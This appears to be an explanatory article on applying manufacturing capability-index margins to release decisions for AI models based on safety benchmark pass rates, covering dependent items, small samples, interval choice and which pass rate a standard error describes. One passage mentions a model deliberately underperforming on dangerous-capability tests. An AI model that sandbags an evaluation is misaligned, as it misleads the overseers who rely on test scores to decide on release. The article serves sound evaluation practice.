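# Standard-error margins on AI benchmark pass rates as a basis for release decisions when test items are not independent

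## The release rule and what its margin promises

AI developers test a new model on safety benchmarks before they release it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as several hundred requests for dangerous advice. A grader (a person, a program or another language model) decides whether the model behaved acceptably on each item. The share of items that pass is the model's pass rate. A release rule compares this pass rate with a release threshold, the level that the model must truly reach. Under the simplest rule, developers release the model if its measured pass rate is at or above the threshold.

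A measured pass rate differs from the true one by chance, because the benchmark contains only some of the requests its makers could have written and a model may answer the same request differently on another occasion. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is the estimated standard deviation of the score over repeated measurements. If a model truly passes 90% of requests of some kind, its score on 400 such requests has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and about 19 measurements in 20 will fall between 87% and 93%.

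A more careful rule releases the model only if its score beats the threshold by at least k standard errors, an amount called the margin. With a threshold of 90%, a standard error of 1.5 points and k = 1.645, the model must score about 92.5%. Equivalently, the score minus k standard errors must reach the threshold. This difference is a one-sided lower confidence bound. At k = 1.645, about 95% of repeated measurements produce a bound below the true pass rate, so a model exactly at the threshold is released only about 5% of the time. Releasing a model whose true pass rate is below the threshold is a false acceptance. Weaker models ordinarily have a smaller chance of release than one exactly at the threshold, so the chance of a false acceptance is ordinarily no more than about 5%.

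All this assumes that the items are independent, meaning that once the overall pass rate is known, the result on one item gives no information about the result on another. Suppose that the 400 requests are really 100 requests in four wordings each, and that the model always passes all four wordings of a request or fails all four. The benchmark then has only 100 independent results, and the score has a standard deviation of 3 points, but a program that counts 400 items will still report 1.5. Measured in true standard deviations, the margin is half as wide as the people relying on it believe.

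The margin rule examined here comes from manufacturing, and the papers that set it out do not discuss AI. Applying it to safety benchmarks extends it to a new field, so the exact assumptions of the original derivation matter.

### Cpk and the fixed cut-off

Factories face a release decision of their own when they approve a production process. Each part has specification limits, a largest and a smallest acceptable size, and the engineers want to know how comfortably the output fits between them. The index Cpk measures this. It is the distance from the process mean to the nearer limit, divided by three process standard deviations:

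Cpk = min[(USL − μ)/3σ, (μ − LSL)/3σ]

Here USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits, μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If a shaft must measure between 9.90 and 10.10 mm, and the machine makes shafts averaging 10.02 mm with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm, the nearer limit is 0.08 mm from the mean and Cpk is 0.08/0.06, or 1.33.

A process capability index of 1.33 is a common requirement. A centred process at that value produces about 64 rejects per million parts, according to *What is Process Capability?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. *Manufacturing capability control for multiple power-distribution switch processes* (Pearn and Shu, 2003) lists 1.33 as the recommended minimum for existing processes and 1.50 for new ones. For safety-critical characteristics, these minimums rise to 1.50 and 1.67.

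Nobody knows the true mean and standard deviation, so engineers measure a sample, often of 20 to 50 parts, and compute an estimate, written Ĉpk. Common practice is to approve the process if Ĉpk is at least 1.33. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, worked out how reliable that practice is. For a sample of n parts and a required level C0, the probability of approval is approximately

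Φ(√n · (Cpk − C0)/σ_C), with σ_C = √(1/9 + Cpk²/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The two terms under the root reflect the uncertainty about the mean and about the standard deviation. At a Cpk of 1.33, σ_C is almost exactly 1 (the paper prints 1.05 at one point, but its own simulation gave 1.00), so an estimate from 32 parts has a standard error of about 0.18.

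If the true Cpk equals C0, the expression inside Φ is zero for any n, so the chance of approval is Φ(0), or one half. The estimates scatter about evenly around the true value, which is also the cut-off, and a larger sample narrows the scatter without moving its center. A larger sample does help reject processes that fall clearly short. By the same formula, a process with a true Cpk of 1.23 passes the 1.33 cut-off about 27% of the time with 32 parts and about 6% of the time with 200. But there is always a band just below the cut-off where the chance of approval is close to one half, and its width shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

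### From a cost ratio to a margin

The same two researchers derive a remedy from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, assign a cost c_FA to a false acceptance and a cost c_FR to a false rejection, and no cost to a correct decision. Let p be the probability, given the sample, that the true capability lies below C0. Approving the process then has an expected cost of p·c_FA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_FR. Approval is the cheaper choice exactly when

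p ≤ c_FR/(c_FA + c_FR) = 1/(1 + λ) = α

where λ is the cost ratio c_FA/c_FR. A manufacturer who thinks a false acceptance 19 times as bad as a false rejection should therefore approve only if p is at most 5%.

To turn this into a rule about the estimate, Jiang and Yang treat the uncertainty about the true capability as a normal distribution centred on Ĉpk, with the standard error SE as its standard deviation. Under that approximation p = Φ((C0 − Ĉpk)/SE). Requiring this to be no greater than α, and solving for the estimate, gives the rule:

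approve if Ĉpk ≥ C0 + k·SE, with k = Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so a standard normal variable exceeds k with probability α. A manufacturer can arrive at the same k by starting from a cost ratio or by stating the tolerated failure probability α directly.

| Cost ratio λ | Tolerated failure probability α | Multiplier k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.842 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.282 |
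| 19 | 5% | 1.645 |
| 99 | 1% | 2.326 |

The row for λ = 1 gives the fixed cut-off, so anyone who approves at 1.33 with no added margin is acting as if both mistakes were equally serious. Jiang and Yang suggest ratios of 20 or more for safety-critical components in cars, aircraft and medical devices, and of 5 to 10 for mass-market consumer products.

A model whose true capability is exactly C0 is approved if its estimate exceeds C0 by at least k standard errors. The probability of this is Φ(−k), the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds k. Since k was chosen to make this probability α, it is 5% at k = 1.645 and 1% at k = 2.326, compared with 50% under the fixed cut-off.

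An α of 5% can mean that, given the estimate from a particular sample, the probability that the process is unfit is at most 5%. It can also mean that a process exactly at the threshold would pass in 5% of repeated evaluations. The pass rate at the threshold depends only on the sampling distribution of the estimate. The probability that a particular process is unfit also depends on how capable processes were likely to be before measurement, and Jiang and Yang's approximation in effect assumes that every capability level was equally plausible. If most candidates are in fact poor, an approved one is more likely to be unfit than α suggests. The pass rate at the threshold is therefore the safer basis for judging a release rule.

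Little of the mathematics is new, as Jiang and Yang acknowledge. Pearn and Lin's *Testing process performance based on capability index C-pk with critical values* (2004) had already computed the estimates that a process must reach for a chosen risk of error, and Pearn and Shu had based approval on lower confidence bounds in 2003. Pearn and Shu's numbers can be used to check the approximation. For an estimate of 1.50 from 100 parts, their numerical method gives a 95% lower bound of 1.315, and the margin formula gives 1.317. Both bounds are below 1.33, so the process does not qualify even though its estimate is well above that threshold. The 2026 paper adds a link from k to a cost ratio, so whoever sets the margin must state how much worse one mistake is than the other.

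### What the derivation assumes

Φ(−k) depends on four conditions. The measurements must be independent draws, because the standard error shrinks with √n only if each new part adds information. The process must be stable, so that there is a single true capability to estimate. The estimate must be approximately normal, or k standard errors will not cut off the intended share of its distribution. The reported standard error must also match the actual spread of the estimate.

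In its manufacturing guidance, NIST defines capability only for a process already under statistical control, and considers about 50 independent values a large enough sample. The handbook accepts the usual normal approximation for 25 or more values but recommends at least 100 for a capability study. A 32-part audit is rather small by that standard.

Jiang and Yang examine the normality assumption most closely. For skewed data they propose the bootstrap, which draws many new samples, with replacement, from the existing measurements and recomputes the estimate each time. The share of recomputed estimates below C0 then replaces the normal formula for p. They tested both versions on simulated, strongly skewed lognormal data, with 32 parts and λ = 10, so that α was about 9%. The bare cut-off approved the process in 99% of trials, the margin rule in 94% and the bootstrap rule in 91%. Jiang and Yang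 correctly present this as a reduction in expected loss. But their loss figures count these approvals as false acceptances, and on that reading a rule designed to tolerate a 9% failure probability approved an unfit process about nine times out of ten. A margin allows for scatter around the estimate, so if skewness pushes the estimate itself too high, the margin is measured from the wrong value.

In a later paper, *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, Jiang and Yang (2026) measured how well the normal formula predicts risk. They simulated 320 processes, drew 250 fresh samples from each, and compared the formula's probability of an estimate below the cut-off with how often the samples gave one. The average gap was 0.041 overall and 0.067 near the threshold, where the decision is most in doubt. These errors are large compared with an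 α of 0.05.

Independence gets much less attention. The later paper states that its framework does not model dependence between a product's dimensions, which are measured sizes such as the diameter of a hole. That dependence does not change the probability of approving any single dimension. The damaging kind is dependence among the measurements used for one estimate, and none of the three papers tests for it. The form of bootstrap that Jiang and Yang use does not account for it either, because it redraws measurements one at a time and so treats them as independent.

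### The simulation and the 880 dimensions

To see how the rule behaves in small samples, Jiang and Yang simulated normal processes with true capabilities from 0.80 to 2.00 and samples of 20 to 200 parts, mostly with 10,000 repetitions per setting. The standard error in their rule depends on the estimate, so the margin widens as the estimate rises. With 32 parts and k = 1.645, the effective cut-off is about 1.69. In the companion paper on instability, where the standard error is fixed at 0.177, the cut-off is 1.62. The table below shows their reported expected losses for 32 parts and a true Cpk of 1.33, counting a false rejection as one unit. The last two columns come from dividing each loss by λ.

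| λ | Loss, fixed cut-off | Loss, margin rule | Implied acceptance, fixed cut-off | Implied acceptance, margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.793 | 0.483 | 40% | 24% |
| 5 | 2.037 | 0.565 | 41% | 11% |
| 10 | 4.021 | 0.553 | 40% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 8.052 | 0.527 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 20.038 | 0.479 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 40.567 | 0.375 | 41% | 0.4% |

The margin rule cuts the loss by 39% at λ = 2 and by 99% at λ = 100. However, the acceptance rates do not fit the theory. A process at the threshold should pass the fixed cut-off half the time, but it passes about 40% of the time. Under the margin rule at λ = 20, it should pass 4.8% of the time, but the table implies a rate of 2.6%.

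Most of the discrepancy arises because Jiang and Yang's simulation puts the process mean exactly midway between the specification limits. Any error in the sample mean then brings it closer to one of the limits and lowers the estimate, so the estimates don't scatter evenly around the true value. The theorem in Jiang and Yang's companion paper excludes this case by requiring one limit to be strictly nearer than the other, and they warn in a remark that the approval probability need not tend to one half under perfect centring. The margin paper nevertheless describes the centred set-up as one in which a single limit is active. Pearn and Shu give the exact distribution of the estimate, which implies that a centred process at 1.33 is accepted under the fixed cut-off about 42% of the time with 32 parts, and near 39% in very large samples.

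The savings reported at a capability of exactly 1.33 also don't fit the loss function, which penalizes a false acceptance only when the true capability is below C0. At 1.33 the process is fit, so the only possible mistake is to reject it. The loss would then be about 0.58 for the fixed cut-off and about 0.97 for the margin rule at λ = 20. The reported figures probably come from 1.32, because the simulated capabilities rise in steps of 0.02 and include 1.32 and 1.34 but not 1.33. At 1.32 the false-acceptance penalty is correct, and the exact distribution gives an acceptance rate of about 40%, as in the table. If so, the savings apply to a process just below the requirement, and for one just above it the margin only adds rejections.

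Neither problem undermines the rule. Pearn and Shu computed lower bounds for processes at many distances from the centre and found that the bound is lowest for off-centre processes, so a centred process is the favourable case. The simulation therefore makes the margin look somewhat stricter than it is, and the theoretical Φ(−k) is the figure to plan with. For an off-centre process at 1.33, tested with 32 parts and k = 1.645, exact calculation gives an acceptance rate between 5% and 6%. The centring problem does not apply to a pass rate, which has only one limit.

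Jiang and Yang also applied the rule to factory data on 880 product dimensions, each measured 32 times. Of these, 582 looked normally distributed and 298 did not. The fixed cut-off of 1.33 approved 396 dimensions. The rule rejected 10 of those 396 at λ = 2, 41 at λ = 10, 65 at λ = 20 and 76 at λ = 50. A manufacturer who adopts λ = 20, the ratio suggested for safety-critical parts, therefore rejects about one in six of the dimensions that the fixed cut-off approves. In the companion paper, they had tested how stable the fixed cut-off's verdicts were by drawing 5,000 bootstrap samples per dimension from the same data. For most dimensions the verdict never changed, but for 7.8% it changed in more than 20% of the resamples, and for 4.8% in more than 30%.

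Those counts help show how many decisions depend on the margin, but the accompanying loss figures are much weaker evidence. At λ = 20 the estimated loss on the normal dimensions falls from 146 to 51, a drop of 65%, but nobody knows the true capability on any of these dimensions. Jiang and Yang score each decision with the same estimated failure probability that the rule uses to make it. The rule minimises that score by construction, so the loss would have fallen even if every probability had been wrong.

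### When the reported standard error is too small

A modest departure from normality should change the derivation's result only slightly, but an error in the standard error affects it directly, by an amount that a simple formula gives.

Let r be the true standard deviation of the measured score divided by the standard error that the tester reports. This ratio is the inflation factor. It equals 1 when the report is right, and in the example of 100 requests in four wordings each it equals 2. The tester sets the margin at k reported standard errors. Measured against the real scatter, which is r times as wide, that margin is worth only k/r standard deviations. A model whose true score lies exactly at the threshold therefore passes with probability

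Φ(−k/r)

The formula still assumes that the score is approximately normal and centred on the true pass rate, and changes only the spread. Acceptance at the threshold is then as follows.

| Inflation factor r | k = 1.282 | k = 1.645 | k = 2.326 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| 2 | 26% | 21% | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 29% | 22% |
| 5 | 40% | 37% | 32% |

With the customary margin of 1.645 standard errors, the probability of false acceptance rises from 5% to about 21% if the calculated standard error is half its proper size, and to 29% if it is a third. As the calculated standard error shrinks further relative to its proper size, the probability approaches 50%, the same as for the fixed cut-off with no margin.

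Doubling the true scatter multiplies the false acceptance rate by a larger factor when the margin is stricter, about four at k = 1.645 and about twelve at k = 2.326. This is because a strict rule relies on the far tail of the distribution, where a small change in width has a large relative effect on probability. Someone who picks k = 1.645 has judged a false acceptance to be 19 times as bad as a false rejection, but with r = 2 the rule behaves like one chosen for a ratio of about 4.

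Adding items does not by itself fix this. If a benchmark grows fourfold and its new items depend on one another as the old ones did, the reported standard error and the true standard deviation both halve, so their ratio r does not change. The score becomes more precise and the margin narrower, but a model at the threshold still has a 21% chance of release. To bring that chance back to 5%, the tester has to multiply the margin by r, which requires knowing r.

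## Applying the rule to a pass rate

On a benchmark of pass/fail items, the measured pass rate p̂ takes the place of the capability estimate in Jiang and Yang's rule, and the release threshold p0 takes the place of the required capability. The standard error follows from the score itself. An item that passes with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent items has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Testers do not know p, so they substitute p̂, and the rule becomes

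release if p̂ ≥ p0 + k·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The cost ratio still determines k. With a threshold of 90%, 400 items and k = 1.645, a model needs 369 passes, or 92.25%, to be released. The standard error of that pass rate is 1.34 points, so the margin is 2.2 points. With 368 passes, the lower bound is 89.8%, so the developer holds the model back.

### Floors and ceilings

A threshold for good behaviour is a floor, because the developer wants evidence that the pass rate is high enough. Developers also run benchmarks of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, where a high score is the bad outcome. The limit there is a ceiling, and the tester subtracts the margin instead of adding it. If ŝ is the share of dangerous tasks that the model completes and s0 is the ceiling, the rule is

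release if ŝ ≤ s0 − k·√(ŝ(1 − ŝ)/n)

With a ceiling of 20%, 100 tasks and k = 1.645, the model may complete at most 14 tasks. If the tester counts every uncompleted task as a pass, the ceiling becomes a floor of 80% and the verdict does not change, so the same mathematics applies to both.

A tester can easily apply the rule in the wrong direction by withholding a model only if its score is significantly above the ceiling. This requires evidence that the model is over the ceiling, when the tester should require evidence that it is under. In the same example, that tester would release any model that completes up to 27 of the 100 tasks. A model whose true rate is exactly 20% would be released about 97% of the time.

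A model may also score below a ceiling because it refuses the tasks or deliberately underperforms. The standard error does not reflect either behavior, so no margin can correct for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, lists both among the explanations to rule out before trusting a low score.

### What a pass/fail result leaves out

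Cpk divides the distance to the specification limit by the spread of the product. Neither quantity depends on how many parts the engineers measure, so a Cpk of 1.33 describes the product itself. For a normal, centred process, it implies 64 rejects per million, according to NIST.

A pass/fail item doesn't record how far a model was from failing. A model that firmly refuses a dangerous request and one that almost complies both earn one pass. The pass rate corresponds to the factory's reject rate, and the tester has to establish it by counting.

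Estimating a low failure rate takes far more data when testers count passes and failures than when they measure a dimension. Engineers can estimate a reject rate of a few dozen per million from 32 measured shafts because they assume that shaft sizes follow a normal curve, which lets them extrapolate beyond the sizes they saw. If a model passes 32 items out of 32, the 95% lower bound on its pass rate is only 91%. To show by counting that fewer than 64 items in a million fail, a tester would need about 47,000 independent items without a failure.

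A tester could still put the standard deviation of a single item, √(p(1 − p)), into the Cpk formula, and the index would then not increase with the number of benchmark items. But this standard deviation depends only on the pass rate, so the index would just restate the pass rate on an unfamiliar scale. Against a 90% limit, a system that passes 95% of items would have an index of 0.08, and reaching 1.33 would require a pass rate of about 99.94%.

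### An index that rises with the number of items

Another option is to divide by the uncertainty of the score. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo et al., 2026) proposes an index of this kind for deciding whether an AI product is good enough to deploy. The procedure has four steps.

1. The developers and the people who will rely on the product agree on a numerical limit, for example that a fraud detector must catch at least 95% of frauds.
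2. With a domain expert, they divide the cases that the product will meet into groups, such as regions or transaction types, and sample at random within each group in realistic proportions.
3. They draw 1,000 bootstrap samples from the test results and take a 95% confidence interval from the recomputed scores.
4. They compute the index, which for a lower limit is

index = (mean − limit)/(mean − lower end of the interval)

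The formula for an upper limit is the mirror image, and a product with both limits gets the smaller of the two values. Albertini and colleagues call a value below 1 unacceptable and a value above 2 excellent. They treat a value of 1 as the minimum, sufficient for non-critical uses with careful monitoring. They do not name the range between 1 and 2, where both of their industrial cases fell.

The index is at least 1 exactly when the lower end of the interval is at or above the limit. A cut-off at 1 is therefore the margin rule with k of about 1.96. Under this rule, a product exactly at the limit should pass 2.5% of the time. An index of 2 corresponds to a k of about 3.9.

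Albertini and colleagues' first case is a system that estimates free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs. The company required the system's estimate to fall within an expert's range on at least 70% of images. The system met this standard on 35 of 42 images, or 83%, with a bootstrap interval of 71.4% to 92.9%. The index was 1.12, and they concluded that the company could consider deployment, with continued monitoring.

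That verdict depends on the type of interval. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative described below, starts at 69.4% for the same 35 successes, which is below the required 70%. This lowers the index to 0.96, which counts as unacceptable. An exact calculation supports this result. A system that is right on exactly 70% of images would get at least 35 of 42 right about 3.8% of the time, more than the 2.5% that a cut-off at 1 should allow.

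The second case is a credit card fraud detector that must catch at least 98% of frauds. It caught 8,951 of 9,033, or 99.1%. Albertini and colleagues report an interval from 98.55% to 99.67% and an index of 1.98, just short of excellent. However, 9,033 independent frauds should give an interval of about ±0.2 points, not ±0.56, and an index of about 5.6. A sample of roughly 1,100 frauds would produce an interval as wide as the published one, and Albertini and colleagues do not explain the difference.

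The detector and its score are the same, so the gap between 1.98 and 5.6 comes entirely from the width of the interval. Adding test items has the same effect. For example, a system might score 95% against a limit of 90%, with an interval of the score ± 1.96 standard errors.

| Items | Standard error | Index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.8 points | 0.9 | Unacceptable |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 1.2 | Above the minimum |
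| 500 | 1.0 points | 2.6 | Excellent |

When the index is used to test whether the pass rate exceeds the limit, it should rise with n, because more items provide more evidence. But "excellent" sounds like a judgement of the product. A system with a true pass rate of 90.5% would get that label against a 90% limit after about 53,000 items, although it fails almost one item in ten. One of the four practitioners whom Albertini and colleagues interviewed liked the index as a way to compare models, but such a comparison is fair only if the models were tested on the same number of items. Anyone used to Cpk, where 1.33 means the same thing for 50 parts as for 5,000, could easily miss this dependence on test size.

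### Perfect scores and small benchmarks

With pass/fail items, the estimated standard error can be badly wrong even when every item is independent. If a model passes 20 items out of 20, p̂ is 1 and the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0. The margin is then zero for any k, so the model clears every possible threshold.

With a threshold of 99%, the margin rule would release a model with a true pass rate of 98% in 67% of cases, because that is how often such a model gets a perfect score on 20 items. It would release a model exactly at 99% in 82% of cases, although k = 1.645 is meant to limit this to 5%. A perfect score on 20 items is much weaker evidence than its standard error of zero suggests. A model with a true pass rate of only 86% would pass all 20 about 5% of the time, so the exact one-sided 95% lower bound on the pass rate is 86%.

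The estimated standard error shrinks as the score approaches 100% and is zero at a perfect score. Good luck near the top of the scale therefore both raises a model's score and narrows its margin.

One remedy is to compute the standard error at the threshold, as √(p0(1 − p0)/n), because that is how much the score varies for a model whose true pass rate is p0. This is equivalent to using the lower end of the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927. The interval contains every pass rate p within k standard errors of the score, when the standard error is computed from p itself.

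The exact bound of Clopper and Pearson (1934) does not use the normal curve. It is the pass rate at which a score at least as high as the measured one would have a probability of exactly 5%. By this standard, a model with no failures needs 29 items to clear a threshold of 90%, 59 items for 95% and 299 for 99%.

The next table compares the three versions for a threshold of 90% and k = 1.645, assuming independent items. Each cell gives the number of passes needed and, in brackets, the chance that a model exactly at the threshold gets that many.

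| Items | Standard error from the score | Standard error from the threshold (Wilson) | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 (12%) | no score suffices | no score suffices |
| 50 | 48 (11%) | 49 (3%) | 49 (3%) |
| 100 | 94 (12%) | 95 (6%) | 96 (2%) |
| 200 | 186 (9%) | 187 (6%) | 188 (3%) |
| 400 | 369 (7%) | 370 (5%) | 371 (4%) |
| 1,000 | 915 (6%) | 916 (5%) | 916 (5%) |

With 100 items or fewer, the usual formula leads to more than twice the intended rate of false acceptance. The numbers of passes the three versions require differ by only one or two, so a good model is only slightly less likely to be accepted under the better versions.

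### The coverage experiments

Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured coverage under conditions meant to resemble language model evaluations. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 in all. They computed several kinds of interval at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

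Bootstrap intervals and intervals based on the normal approximation (the score plus or minus a multiple of its standard error) fell well short of their stated coverage on the small benchmarks. The exact interval was wider than necessary. Only the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to their stated coverage at small sizes, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. The Bayesian method starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. After S passes in N items, it describes the pass rate by a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S. For 20 passes out of 20, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 87% by this method and 88% by Wilson's.

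They also show the problem in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. For three of the six models, including GPT-4, the normal interval either extended outside 0 to 100% or had zero width.

Because these simulations average over all pass rates, they understate how often the intervals miss the true rate at the high rates that safety thresholds require. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, held the true rate fixed at values up to 95%. At high rates with fewer than 50 items, the coverage of a nominal 95% normal interval was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. Perfect scores account for much of this. A model with a true rate of 95% passes 20 items out of 20 in 36% of attempts. The interval then shrinks to the single value of 100% and misses the true rate. All of these misses put the lower bound too high,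 the kind of error that leads to false acceptance.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate on 15 to 100 items, based on simulations of small evaluations using synthetic data and samples of real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly every setting, and Arawjo strongly advises against them below 100 items. Anglin also found the basic bootstrap unreliable at high pass rates. If every item passes, every bootstrap sample is perfect too, so the interval has zero width even though the true pass rate may be below 100%. These findings count against the bootstrap step in Albertini and colleagues' procedure, at least for a test of 42 images.

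Some researchers already use the better intervals. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how Claude, Gemini and GPT models respond to one scenario in different settings, ran each combination 30 times. Many behaviours appeared in all 30 runs or in none. The study therefore reports Wilson intervals, which range from 88.6% to 100% for 30 out of 30.

A release rule uses only one end of the interval, and an interval with good overall coverage can still err too often at that end. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, compared one-sided bounds and found that only the exact method guarantees its stated coverage at every true rate. Wilson's upper bound tends to cover the true rate too often when that rate is low and not often enough when it is high. By symmetry, the opposite holds for its lower bound. Wilson's method is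 therefore mostly cautious for a floor near 100% or a ceiling near zero, but it can be too lenient for a ceiling set at a high score, such as 80% of hacking tasks.

Many statisticians dislike the exact bound because it is usually stricter than its nominal level. Garthwaite and colleagues show that with 20 items, a nominal 97.5% bound often has coverage above 98.5%. The extra strictness seems a reasonable trade for a guarantee if the developer has judged a false acceptance to be 19 times as bad as a false rejection.

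### Are large benchmarks safe?

People usually defend the normal approximation by saying that it works on large benchmarks. Anthropic relies on the approximation in its published advice on evaluations, which is to report the standard error with each score and take the score ± 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval. Bowyer and colleagues accept the approximation for benchmarks with thousands of items, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and perform no worse on large samples, so a tester gains nothing by using the riskier method.

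Safety benchmarks vary widely in size. *Safety Game* (2025), a paper on making models safer without retraining them, uses normal intervals for three test sets of 11,435, 662 and 221 items. At a pass rate of 90%, the interval would be about ±0.5 points on the largest set and ±4 points on the smallest. The largest set is well within the range of sizes for which Bowyer and colleagues consider normal intervals reliable, but the smallest is outside it.

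The accuracy of the approximation depends on the expected number of failures as well as the number of items. Suppose the threshold is 99.9%. A model exactly at the threshold fails one item in 1,000 on average, and it gets a perfect score on a 1,000-item benchmark 37% of the time. A perfect score makes the margin zero, so the rule releases the model. Even with 3,000 items and k = 1.645, the chance of false acceptance is 20%, because the rule accepts either no failures or one. The exact bound accepts only a perfect score at that size, which keeps the chance at 5%. For very strict thresholds, the usual standard error is unsafe even on benchmarks with thousands of independent items.

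### What developers do in practice

The Frontier Model Forum's report on how its member companies test for dangerous capabilities gives only loose guidance on statistical uncertainty. It says that assessment results "may include error margins or confidence intervals" but gives no rule for how large a margin should be. Where direct evidence is limited, it allows for expert judgement with added safety margins, again without a formula. It also says that developers may choose to test more models than necessary, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra assessment. This is the reasoning behind a cost ratio above 1, but the report gives no ratio. The report covers the industry as a whole, so an individual company may follow a stricter rule.

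Many of the thresholds are also not scores. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, records one example in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under Anthropic's revised wording, a model reaches the CB-2 threshold if it could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists in developing novel chemical or biological weapons from start to finish. That wording includes no pass rate from which to measure k standard errors.

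Anthropic has also moved away from simple cut-offs. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling individual capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview.

An early version of Anthropic's policy included a different kind of numerical buffer. The company designed its evaluations to trigger somewhat below the capability levels that concerned it, aiming for a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective training compute, and planned to test after every fourfold increase. This buffer protects against a model improving past a threshold between tests, rather than against the chance error in a single score that a standard-error margin covers. To use a standard-error margin with a threshold written in words, a developer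 would first have to decide which benchmark score corresponds to the threshold, and the standard error does not include the uncertainty in that decision.

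## Which pass rate the standard error describes

A standard error estimates how much a score would vary over repeated measurements, so its correct size depends on what changes between repetitions. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on 360 of 400 requests for dangerous advice. The tester could repeat the measurement by running the same 400 requests again, writing 400 new ones of the same kind, or releasing the model and recording how it answers its users. The scores would vary by a different amount in each case, and perhaps around a different average.

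Benchmark accuracy is the model's expected score on the exact items in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is its expected score over the wider population of items that the benchmark represents. The pass rate in use is the share of real requests that the model handles acceptably after release. If the 400 items are easier than others of their kind, benchmark accuracy is higher than generalised accuracy. If users also make requests that the benchmark's makers did not anticipate, the pass rate in use may be lower still. A margin of 1.645 standard errors keeps false acceptance near 5% only for the pass rate that the standard error describes.

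### The two accuracies in NIST AI 800-3

The terms benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy come from NIST AI 800-3, a report published in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) shows the difference in practice by testing 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). None of these is a safety benchmark, but the same statistics apply to any pass rate.

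NIST's *New Report* summarises a comparison of several 95% confidence intervals for each model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The simplest interval uses the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, which for pass/fail items is practically the same as the standard error in the margin rule. According to the report, this interval was much too wide for benchmark accuracy, but it was valid for generalised accuracy if the items behave like independent random draws from the population. Running each item several times gave a narrower interval, and statistical mixed models, which need further assumptions, gave an even narrower one.

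Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. There is then good evidence that one model is better at the benchmark's questions, but not that it is better at similar questions in general.

Researchers do not always distinguish between the two pass rates. *TerraBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with data about the Earth, reports bootstrap intervals as a measure of "finite-benchmark uncertainty". The bootstrap here redraws items, which imitates choosing a fresh benchmark, so the intervals describe generalised accuracy and are too wide for the score on the existing items. In a release rule, this mistake would only make the margin more cautious. Using the narrower interval for the existing items to judge generalised accuracy would be dangerous, because it would make the margin too small.

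### Data variance and prediction variance

A pass/fail result varies for two reasons. Items differ in difficulty, and a model may answer the same item differently on another occasion. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variance due to the choice of items the data variance, and the variance due to the model's changing answers the prediction variance. If p_i is the model's probability of passing item i, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities over the n items, then

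p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/n) Σ (p_i − p̄)² + (1/n) Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

The left side is the total variance of a single result. The first term on the right is the data variance, and the second is the prediction variance. Dividing any of the three by n and taking the square root gives the corresponding standard error. The table shows the results for three models, each with an average pass rate of 90% on 400 unrelated items.

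| How the model behaves | Data variance | Prediction variance | Standard deviation over reruns of the same items | Standard deviation over fresh sets of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every item 90% of the time | 0 | 0.09 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Always passes 300 items, passes the other 100 60% of the time | 0.03 | 0.06 | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Always passes 360 items, always fails 40 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 points |

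The simple standard error depends only on the average, so it is about 1.5 points in every row. That is correct for generalised accuracy in all three cases, but for benchmark accuracy only in the first. A tester who used it to judge benchmark accuracy in the second case would release a model exactly at the threshold about 2% of the time instead of 5%.

Real benchmarks show the same contrast. NIST describes a set of models that averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. One task consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to the next. Data variance therefore makes up a larger share of the variance on the table problems.

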